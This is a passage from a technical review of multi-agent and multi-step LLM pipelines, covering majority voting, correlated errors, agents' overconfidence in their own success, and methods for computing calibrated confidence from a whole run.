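If each premise has its own source and all three agents read it, voting adds only 6 points. The result is best when each agent has a different source and uses it for all five premises. A bad source then spoils many of one agent's subanswers at once, which lowers the conjunction's accuracy only a little, and the other two agents can still outvote that agent.

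Counting votes also discards the agents' reasoning. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that merges the agents' reasoning into a tree and has another model judge only the points where the tree branches. With small models, the method beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average. Where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school maths problems and 82% on competition problems. It would do almost nothing about the outdated page, because no agent has the right answer in that case.

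### A million steps without an error

Voting on each step has had one major success. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

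Each model call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

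If the right answer has only one rival, and each vote is right with probability p, waiting for a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose a single vote is wrong once in 1,000 moves, the order of magnitude that Meyerson and colleagues report for short responses. One vote per move would then leave about 1,000 wrong moves in the full solution. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would leave about one wrong move, and requiring a lead of three would leave about a 1 in 1,000 chance of any error in the whole solution. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on whole solutions would not have worked, because almost no attempt would have been entirely right.

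These steps suited voting unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy and everything else the model needed, so each call only had to carry out an instruction. Every move had exactly one right answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched. The steps were also about equally hard, and the errors were mostly random.

To test for shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. But the sample was too small to rule out correlated errors. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be expected to contain almost no coincidences if the errors were independent, and only about one if their correlation were 0.1. The full run showed signs of dependence. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence predicts, though discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number.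 One move also took 18 votes to settle, for no apparent reason.

One move that the model usually got wrong would probably have ruined the run, and Pushkin and Abbé found such moves in Checkers Jumping. The grant pipeline's lookups are also less suitable for voting than Hanoi moves, because they depend on records outside the prompt, and one outdated record can make every vote wrong.

### The Six Sigma Agent

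In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of voting for business tasks such as checking invoices. They work for Lyzr, which sells AI agents. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. They calculate that if each agent has a 5% error rate, a majority of five is wrong 0.11% of the time. They report reaching the Six Sigma standard by adding agents, up to 13, when a vote is contested.

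The calculation assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors. But a new seed changes only the random part of a model's errors, so it doesn't remove a misreading that recurs on every run. Patel and colleagues themselves report an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 after they varied the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), and 0.08 between models from different families.

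Their own theorem on correlated errors shows how much this matters. It treats the agents as failing or succeeding together with probability ρ and as independent otherwise, so the majority's error rate is

ρp + (1 − ρ) × (error rate of an independent majority),

where p is now the error rate of one agent. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.08, the first term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million. That is still far better than a single agent's 50,000, but more than a thousand times the advertised 3.4.

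Under Patel and colleagues' formula, eleven agents miss the standard even with no correlation, and thirteen meet it only if the correlation is at most about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues made an algebra mistake when solving the formula, so they state that eleven agents can meet the standard with a correlation of up to 0.99.

Adding agents to contested votes can't close the gap, because agents that share an error often agree with each other. Even if errors are independent, at least four of five agents are wrong about 30 times per million. If those agents give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without adding more agents. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share, so the 3.4 figure is best read as what voting could achieve if errors were independent.

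### Do some arrangements multiply errors by 17?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, compared single agents with four ways of arranging several agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark with equal computing budgets, and reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for agents under a central coordinator. The success rates show that independent agents did not give 17 times as many wrong answers, although the 17.2 figure seems to be a reason not to use them at all.

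| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The amplification figure of 17.2 estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already failed on 53% of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the overall success rates in the table imply a slightly lower ratio. After they accounted for other features of the arrangements, the amplification figure didn't significantly predict performance.

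*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the 17.2 figure next to a theorem that should have raised doubts about it. If n agents handle separate subtasks with independent errors, and the whole fails when any error survives, the whole can fail at most n times as often as one agent. By Adams's theorem, this limit holds even without independence. The systems in Google's main comparison had at most four agents, so the limit for them would be four, not 17.2.

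The study also doesn't test majority voting, because the system joined the independent agents' outputs together without comparing them. Their poor results therefore show what happens when nobody checks the parts, though some of the loss may come from splitting one computing budget among several agents.

The type of task mattered much more than the averages suggest. On financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every arrangement of several agents did worse than a single agent, and using independent agents lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%.

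A coordinator can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an error reached most of a multi-agent system quickly when messages passed through a hub, and more slowly when the agents communicated in a decentralized way. The two studies measured different things, and their findings are compatible if a hub stops the errors it detects and passes the rest on to every agent.

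## Are multi-step systems overconfident in their final answers?

Multiplying the confidence in each premise gives a result that is too high if the premises are overconfident, but too low if they tend to fail together. Finding out which effect is larger in real systems requires measurement, and the most detailed measurements come from three experiments by Lin and colleagues. These experiments and other work from 2025 and 2026 show that agents usually overstate their confidence in their final answers, sometimes by 40 points or more. Some newer models state confidence much closer to their actual accuracy, and a few results show underconfidence.

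### Four unrelated questions

The first experiment closely resembles the grant pipeline. Lin and colleagues grouped school maths problems and trivia questions into chains of four, and counted a chain as right only if all four answers were right. They used Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model whose weights anyone can download. It answered the four questions either in one conversation or in four separate ones, and stated its confidence in each answer. Each row of the table covers 150 chains.

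| Questions | Single answers right | ECE of single answers | Chains right | ECE of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one conversation | 78% | 0.175 | 42% | 0.420 |
| Maths, separate conversations | 79% | 0.184 | 38% | 0.528 |
| Trivia, one conversation | 74% | 0.159 | 29% | 0.361 |
| Trivia, separate conversations | 73% | 0.203 | 29% | 0.466 |

The model stated between 90% and 98% confidence in its single answers. Multiplying the four confidences made the calibration error 2.3 to 2.9 times as large. The product predicted that 65% to 91% of the chains would be right, depending on the condition.

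Only the maths chains answered in one conversation gave any sign of correlated errors, and the evidence was weak. They still illustrate how overconfidence and dependence combine. The stated confidences multiplied to 0.840 on average, while the model's actual accuracies multiplied to only 0.372. Overconfidence in the single answers therefore made the product 0.468 too high. But errors fell in the same chains slightly more often than independence predicts, so 0.420 of the chains were right, which is 0.048 more than the accuracies alone predict. The net overestimate was

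0.468 − 0.048 = 0.420.

Dependence cancelled about a tenth of the error that overconfidence had caused. (Lin and colleagues' summary of this experiment reads as if both amounts added to the overestimate, but their formula subtracts the second.)

A pipeline whose premises share a source could have much more dependence than this. In the register mix-up described earlier, dependence raised the conclusion's probability by 23 points, about five times as much as in these chains. The questions here were unrelated, no answer fed into a later question, and they could share only the conversation. The average correlation between errors was just 0.089, and its 95% interval (0.023 to 0.159) narrowly excludes zero. Since Lin and colleagues tested four conditions, one result like this could be due to chance.

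The cost of overconfidence also depends on the number of premises. If a model states confidence c in each premise and is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the product is too high by

cⁿ − pⁿ.

With the figures from the maths chains (c = 0.957 and p = 0.782), the overestimate is about 17 points for one premise and 47 for four. It peaks at 56 points with eight or nine premises, then shrinks because both products approach zero. With twenty premises it is 41 points, but the pipeline would report 42% confidence in conclusions that are right less than 1% of the time.

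### A forecast at every step

An agent can also state its chance of success directly, without the multiplication. In their second experiment, Lin and colleagues gave the same Qwen model 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. At each of up to six steps, the agent could look up an article or give its final answer, and it also stated the probability that its final answer would be right.

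| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean forecast | Share of those runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

The forecasts were 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps together was only 0.125, which doesn't show most of this change.

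The agent's mean forecast fell from 84% at step 3 to 45% at step 6, so the agent was not growing more sure of itself. The two averages cover different groups of runs, because two thirds of the runs finished at step 3. Of those, 77% were right, so the runs that continued were mostly the ones going badly. The agent lowered its forecasts for them, but by much less than it should have.

Even a forecast that never changes can go from too low to too high in this way. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 60 find the right answer quickly and stop, while only 10 of the other 40 eventually succeed. An agent that always forecasts 60% is 10 points too low at the start, because 70 of the runs will succeed. Once the 60 quick runs have stopped, it is 35 points too high, because only 25% of the remaining runs will succeed. The agent always has access to its step number, so it could adjust its forecast to account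 for this.

Lin and colleagues then gave the same 300 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger Google model from 2026. It answered 72% correctly, compared with Qwen's 66%, but its ECE was twice as high, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early in its runs and 61 points late. The late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, since Gemini usually finished in two or three steps. The early figure is much more reliable, and it shows that Gemini lacked Qwen's initial caution.

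Most of Qwen's runs lasted exactly three steps, so this experiment can't show much about long tasks. The grading was based on matching the expected wording, so it may have counted some right answers as wrong, which would make both models seem more overconfident than they were.

### Fifty steps in a simulated household

The third experiment used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs and completed the task in 51% of them. Llama-3.1-8B made 416 usable runs and completed the task in 32%. Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it didn't increase the number of moves still needed, which a built-in expert planner can calculate from any position.

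Multiplying Qwen's actual step accuracies gives a 13.9% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. Qwen did so 27.4% of the time, almost twice as often. Yet over the last ten steps, Qwen's own forecasts of success were 42 percentage points too high, and Llama's were 83 points too high.

These results are compatible because the two numbers were produced differently. Lin and colleagues calculated the 13.9% afterwards by multiplying the steps' accuracy rates, not from anything the agent stated. If those rates are accurate, only dependence between the steps can make the product wrong, and positive dependence makes it too low. The agent produced the forecast directly, with no rule connecting it to the step accuracies, so it could be far too high even though the steps were positively dependent.

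The two figures also describe different events, since the 27.4% is about avoiding wrong steps and the forecast is about completing the task. An agent can wander around the house without ever making its position worse and still run out of time. The late forecasts also cover only runs that hadn't finished after 40 steps. Qwen's easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time, so most of the easy successes were no longer included by then, as in HotpotQA.

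Qwen's early forecasts were about 12 points too low, so it moved from underconfidence to overconfidence in this experiment too. Llama's forecasts were already 30 points too high in the first ten steps. Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four combinations of model and task they tested, but found early underconfidence only with the two Qwen models.

The agents also stated their confidence in each action, but these figures were too low. Qwen's step confidence was about 22 points too low in the first ten steps and 31 points too low in the last ten. Since roughly 96% of its steps counted as right, its early step confidence must have averaged about 74%. Multiplying 74% across ten steps gives 5%, while Qwen's direct forecast at that stage was about 40% and the actual success rate was 51%. The product of the stated confidences was therefore far too low for the household tasks, although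 it was far too high for the maths chains.

Some of this apparent underconfidence comes from the lenient definition of a right step. Opening an empty drawer counts as right if it doesn't lengthen the planner's route. An agent would reasonably give a lower number if it took "confidence in this action" to mean the chance that the action will help.

The definition of a correct step also affects the measured dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues ran the same games several times, which let them compare runs of equal difficulty. With the lenient definition, the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right was 0.035 for Qwen. When a step had to make progress to count as right, the correlation rose to 0.395. Differences in difficulty between games can't explain this correlation, so it is better evidence than the product gap that errors at one step make errors at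 later steps more likely.

The first wrong step usually came early, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents stated around 85% confidence in that step. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later recovered to a position as good as before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to complete the task. Lin and colleagues blame the steps the agents used to undo the damage. Repairable mistakes might do less harm in a pipeline without a tight limit on steps.

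The forecasts were also poor at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. In random pairs of forecasts, one from a successful run and one from a failed run, Qwen's forecast was higher for the successful run 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Llama's was higher only 29% of the time, so its confidence was actively misleading. A simple forecast based only on the step number scored 76% and 77%, respectively. Both agents were fairly small models tested in a single simulated environment, and Llama's figures leave out three of its 16 batches of runs, which Lin and colleagues discarded because the expert planner took too long. The results therefore can't establish how current leading models behave over fifty steps.

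### Finished work looks convincing

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested stronger models on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files on average. A separate run of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success at different points. During the work, this run received the agent's work so far. Afterwards, it received the task and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and could explore the changed code but not run tests.

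| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Estimate for the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models became less confident as they worked, and Claude's estimate ended up 10 points too low. The estimates jumped once the models had a finished patch to review. On average, the three models solved about 28% of the tasks, but their average estimate for a finished patch was 70%.

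Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts a model from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading the patch, it estimated 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

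The final call of a pipeline may be in a similar position. If it receives five neat subanswers, nothing in them shows that one search failed three times before it returned a company with almost the right name. But giving the final call the whole record may not be enough. Estimates fell during the work, but they were almost equally low for runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed, with average differences of at most 5 points. Claude's average estimate came close to its true success rate between halfway and three quarters of the way through, largely because the estimate was passing the true rate as it fell.

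Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell successes from failures either. Estimates based only on the task description and the original code ranked a success above a failure 62% of the time for GPT, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini. For estimates made after seeing the patch, the figures were 58%, 55% and 51%. With 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the patch made the estimates more informative.

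Agreement between models would have been falsely reassuring. Before the work began, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models did not consistently favour their own work. GPT gave its own patches higher estimates than other models' patches, while Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own. Both were overconfident whether they rated their own patches or another model's.

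*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that confidence fell during long tasks. Agents stated 77% confidence on average halfway through and 65% at the end. They succeeded 31% of the time, so their overconfidence shrank from 46 points to 34. Lin and colleagues found a drift towards overconfidence, but they measured it differently. They compared forecasts at the same step number, so runs that succeeded quickly dropped out of the later comparisons. *Last Step Matters* compares forecasts at the same fraction of each run's length, which keeps those runs in.

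Models are overconfident even on short tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though newer and more capable Claude models tended to do so less. An agent's overconfidence on short tasks is enough to explain its overconfidence on long ones, and Lin and colleagues' chains show how quickly such errors grow when a pipeline multiplies them.

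### Searching for evidence

The grant pipeline looks up its subanswers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that search can make a model more confident in its mistakes, while running code can make it less confident in them. They compared three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters: one that used no tools, one that could use a tool when prompted, and one that had been trained to use it. To keep the comparison fair, they measured confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong.

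| Confidence in wrong answers | No tool | Prompted to use a tool | Trained to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Web search, everyday factual questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Running code, school competition maths | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search almost always returns something that looks relevant, even when the answer isn't there. Code gives a definite result, and a crash is a clear sign of trouble. This is plausible, but the search questions were about facts and the coding questions were about maths, so the subject could also explain the difference. A maths pipeline that searches for theorems, or a factual one that checks dates with code, might behave differently.

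Greater confidence in mistakes also doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration overall. On the everyday factual questions, training the model to search made it more confident when it was wrong, but also raised its accuracy from 16% to 43%.

Tests of web-browsing agents give the best evidence of how larger models do on questions with several parts. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about Korean topics, each with at least four steps or conditions. Almost half ask for the one thing that meets several separate conditions, such as a song that has a five-character title, was the fourth track on a 2025 album, and contains a certain word seven times. Each agent could make ten searches.

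| Model | Right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 32 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 31% | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31% | 38 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30% | 18 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23% | 24 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11% | 57 points |

Three of these models were right about equally often, yet their calibration errors ranged from 18 to 38 points. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate by far, but DeepSeek's confidence was much closer to its success rate. Calibration error by itself doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. But a model that is right 11% of the time and has an error of 57 points must be overconfident, because its confidence can't be more than 11 points below its accuracy.

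Early browsing agents already had this problem. On a similar Chinese test, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) reported calibration errors between 39 and 65 points for AI search products from companies such as xAI, Perplexity and ByteDance. The questions and models differ too much to compare these figures directly with the Korean ones.

Stated confidence can still help to choose between answers, even when the numbers are far too high. In *BrowseConf* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 was right about 53% of the time when it stated between 90% and 94% confidence. But its answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as its overall accuracy of 30%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was too high but still helped to choose between answers, with three ways of asking agents for it. A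 grant office could use such numbers to decide which applications to check first, as long as it didn't treat 92% confidence as a 92% chance of being right.

### Does confidence fall as questions get longer?

A well-calibrated pipeline should state lower confidence in an answer that depends on five lookups than in one that depends on two. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the audit introduced earlier, allows a rough test of this with 41 questions about financial documents, each needing two to five linked lookups. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers (three attempts per question).

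| Linked lookups | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 100% |
| 3 | 27 | 93% |
| 4 | 51 | 76% |
| 5 | 21 | 67% |

Its confidence was therefore about right, or even slightly low, for the shortest questions, and at least 23 points too high for the longest. An average over all the questions hides this difference, just as the average over all steps did in HotpotQA. The last row covers only seven different questions, and the lookup counts come from the design of the documents, without evidence that each lookup is necessary. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if a model based its confidence on how good its answer looks, without allowing for how many things had to go right.

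More generally, confidence may not fall enough as questions get harder. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, which are now old. When the agents stated their confidence directly, the ECE was 0.12 on simple factual questions, 0.45 on graduate-level science questions and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. High confidence causes little calibration error when nearly all answers are right, but the same confidence causes a large error on hard questions, where more answers are wrong.

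Bad grading can exaggerate all these figures. The grader in the financial audit marked some correct answers wrong because they gave a date, amount or company name in an unexpected form. A more flexible check changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right. Under the original grading, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence. A provisional regrading cut that share to about half, so a good part of the measured overconfidence came from the grader, though many confident mistakes remained.

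### Good calibration and too much caution

In the same audit, Fable 5's average confidence fell from 92% to 88% when irrelevant documents surrounding the evidence made it harder to find, while its accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence stayed at about 98%. Fable 5's low confidence was also warranted. After the irrelevant documents were added, it stated less than 60% confidence in six answers, and only one of them was right.

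On a test of reasoning with proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's accuracy was only 41%, while Gemini 3, the second most accurate model, had a calibration error of 0.27. Despite the low averages for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 0.5 and 0.75, respectively, at some confidence levels.

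GPT-5.5 was also fairly well calibrated when *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) asked it whether it could complete tasks on a computer's command line. Its ECE was 0.19 on 46 tasks. This fell to 0.14 after changes to the software around the model, but the improvement could be due to chance. With so few tasks, even a perfectly calibrated agent could easily have an ECE of around 0.1, because a few lucky or unlucky results can shift a whole group's success rate. GPT-5.5's true error may therefore be smaller than measured. However, its calibration error was 32 points on the Korean browsing questions, so good calibration on one kind of task doesn't guarantee it on another.

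Models can also be too cautious. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions whose answers the models had no way of knowing. Strong models often stated 25% confidence on these, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right considerably more often. Among four trained search agents in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025), Search-R1 had the lowest rate of overconfident answering, at 0.23, but the highest rate of excessive caution, at 0.19. Training that makes an agent wait for better evidence can also make it delay answering when it already has enough.

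Underconfidence compounds in a pipeline just as overconfidence does. If the five grant premises are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the conclusion is right 90% of the time. If the model assigns only 90% confidence to each premise, each figure is 8 points too low, and their product, 59%, is 31 points too low. An office that checks every application below 80% by hand would then check all of them, including the nine out of ten that the pipeline got right.

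## Can a pipeline compute the right confidence for its final answer?

Agents can overstate their confidence by 40 points, and the product of the premise confidences can be too high or too low. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate a better figure from the record of the whole run. Some methods give a probability. Others give only a risk score, which ranks answers from safer to riskier, or a set of possible answers with a limit on how often the set may leave out the correct one.

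Most of this work uses AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a method ranks answers by confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Passing doubt from step to step

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step of a run an uncertainty U, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the words it wrote. They multiply it by a weight W, which grows as the agent strays from the question or as its search results match its actions less well. A small statistical model, trained on steps that people labelled by hand, turns these signs of drift into weights. The score for a run of n steps is

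√(((W₁U₁)² + … + (WₙUₙ)²) / n).

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on HotpotQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.669 for the best method that didn't combine steps. The weights didn't help with GPT-4o, where the weighted score reached 0.778 and a plain geometric mean of the step uncertainties reached 0.785.

The formula divides by n, so fifty equally doubtful premises get the same score as five. That may be harmless when comparing runs of similar length, but fifty such premises are far less likely than five to all be true.

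Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, add up two kinds of uncertainty at each step. One is the step's own uncertainty when all the earlier decisions are fixed. The other is what the step inherits because those decisions could have gone differently. In symbols, if yₜ is the decision at step t,

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces the uncertainty about this one.

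In the Greyhound example, suppose the first lookup names Kevin Drew in half of all runs and another musician in the other half, and each name always leads to its own city. The city lookup adds no uncertainty once the name is fixed, so a method that examined only that step would find none. But the resulting city still has one full bit of uncertainty, which comes from the first lookup.

Duan and colleagues estimate the inherited uncertainty by sampling ten possible decisions at each step, continuing from one of them at random, and repeating the whole run ten times. The more the ten decisions at one step differ, the more uncertainty later steps inherit.

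Averaged over five models on tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an AUROC of 0.771, while averaging each step's own uncertainty gave 0.748. Leaving out the uncertainty a step inherits from earlier ones lowered the score by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model.

However, the sum is not the uncertainty of the whole run. In the Greyhound example, the two steps contribute 1 bit each, although the run contains only one uncertain choice. The method then rescales the sum to make long and short runs comparable. Counting an early doubt again at each step that depends on it may well improve a ranking, but it doesn't produce a probability. Duan and colleagues tested only how well the scores rank or select answers.

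An error that every sample shares is a more serious problem. If all the samples rely on the same outdated register, they agree, and UProp measures almost no uncertainty to pass on.

Both methods also had weaker results when *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested them on newer models and three sets of agent tasks. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average AUROC was 0.595 for SAUP and 0.588 for UProp. The paper's own method links each step to the earlier steps it seems to depend on and passes uncertainty along those links. It also adds a weighted average of the uncertainty at all earlier steps, with older steps counting for less. The links suit a pipeline in which some premises are unrelated, but the method raised the average AUROC only to 0.656.

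### A network of stages

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events connected by arrows, with a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events pointing to it. It can represent the register mix-up exactly, using an arrow from the event "the pipeline has the right firm's entry" to each of the five premises. The network then gives the 82% calculated earlier.

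In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a simpler network for a pipeline that answers questions from retrieved documents. The pipeline has a planner, an evaluator that judges whether the evidence suffices, and a generator that writes the answer. For the planner and the evaluator, they reran each stage several times and measured how far the new outputs differed in meaning from the one the pipeline had used. For the generator, they asked the model whether it was sure of its answer and took the probability it assigned to "yes". These signals set the probability that each stage is sound. A final table combines the stages and counts the whole run as a failure if any stage fails.

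On 200 questions from HotpotQA, the network's ECE with GPT-4.1-Nano was 0.11 and its AUROC was 0.72. On 200 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the network greatly overestimated the chance of a wrong answer, and its ECE was 0.49. Its Brier score of 0.48 was also worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, which would score 0.25.

The gate explains much of this. A run can fail at some stage and still end in the right answer, so

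Pr(wrong answer) = Pr(some stage fails) × Pr(wrong answer | some stage fails),

assuming that the answer is always right when no stage fails. The gate sets the last factor to 1. Suppose each of the three stages is sound 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then sound 51% of the time, and the gate puts the chance of a wrong answer at 49%. But on a yes-or-no question, an answer that follows from a bad plan may be right half the time by luck, which brings the true figure down to 24%. HotpotQA mostly asks for names and short phrases, which a failed search seldom produces by accident, so the gate is closer to the truth there.

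The gate's input signals were also poor. On StrategyQA, the planner's AUROC was 0.41 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.47 with GPT-4.1-Nano, both below chance. A planner that words its searches differently each time looks uncertain by this measure, even if every version would find the right page. The gate can't give such a signal less weight. With both models, the generator's signal alone ranked the answers better than the whole network did. Donaldson and colleagues attribute the better calibration on HotpotQA to its difficulty. A method that predicts many failures will look better calibrated on a test where many answers are wrong.

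A designer could replace the gate with a table estimated from past runs, but the table would need a row for every combination of sound and failed stages. That is 8 rows for three stages, 32 for five and over a million for twenty. Most of those combinations would never occur in the data.

### Learning from finished runs

Another approach leaves out the theory of how errors combine and learns from past runs how often similar ones succeeded. Zhang and colleagues collect the probabilities that a model assigned to its words at every step and summarize them in 48 numbers, called features. Some features describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it fluctuates within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps, the number of steps and the length of the text. A logistic regression then turns the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a probability:

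c = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈)).

Training adjusts the weights w and constant b so that c matches the outcomes of the past runs as closely as possible. One version sets many of the weights to zero.

Such a calibrator can learn the effect of dependence because its training labels describe whole answers. Suppose past grant pipelines stated 90% for each of five premises, and reliance on a shared register entry raised the share of correct conclusions to 82%. A calibrator fitted to those outcomes will give about 82%, while the product rule ignores them and gives 59%. But the calibrator can assign different confidences only to runs whose features differ. If half the pipelines share a register and half don't, and the features don't show which, it will give both groups the same confidence, somewhere between their two accuracy rates.

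Learning from outcomes also corrects overconfidence in the premises, which can matter more than accounting for dependence between their errors. In the chains of four unrelated questions described earlier, Lin and colleagues fitted a rule that combined the four stated confidences without any information about which errors coincide. This rule removed most of the calibration error that came from simply multiplying the confidences.

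For each test, Zhang and colleagues needed up to about 500 runs, each labeled by whether the final answer was right. They used a simple formula because more complex models overfitted such small samples. On graduate-level science questions, the calibrator cut the ECE from 0.45 for stated confidence to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The remaining disagreement leaves some doubt about very small calibration errors, such as the 0.03 that Zhang and colleagues report for Humanity's Last Exam. The method works only with models whose providers release word probabilities.

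Transfer to new tasks is the main weakness. The next table compares calibrators trained on other tests with those trained on runs from the same test.

| Trained on | Used on | ECE | ECE if trained on the same test | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Simple factual questions | Graduate-level science | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
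| Multiple-choice exam questions | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Seven tests together | GAIA | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Subject matter did not predict all of these results. Zhang and colleagues had classed the exam questions and Humanity's Last Exam as the same kind of task, yet the transfer between them failed worst, while the transfer to StrategyQA worked. They suggest that the format of the answer matters as much as the topic.

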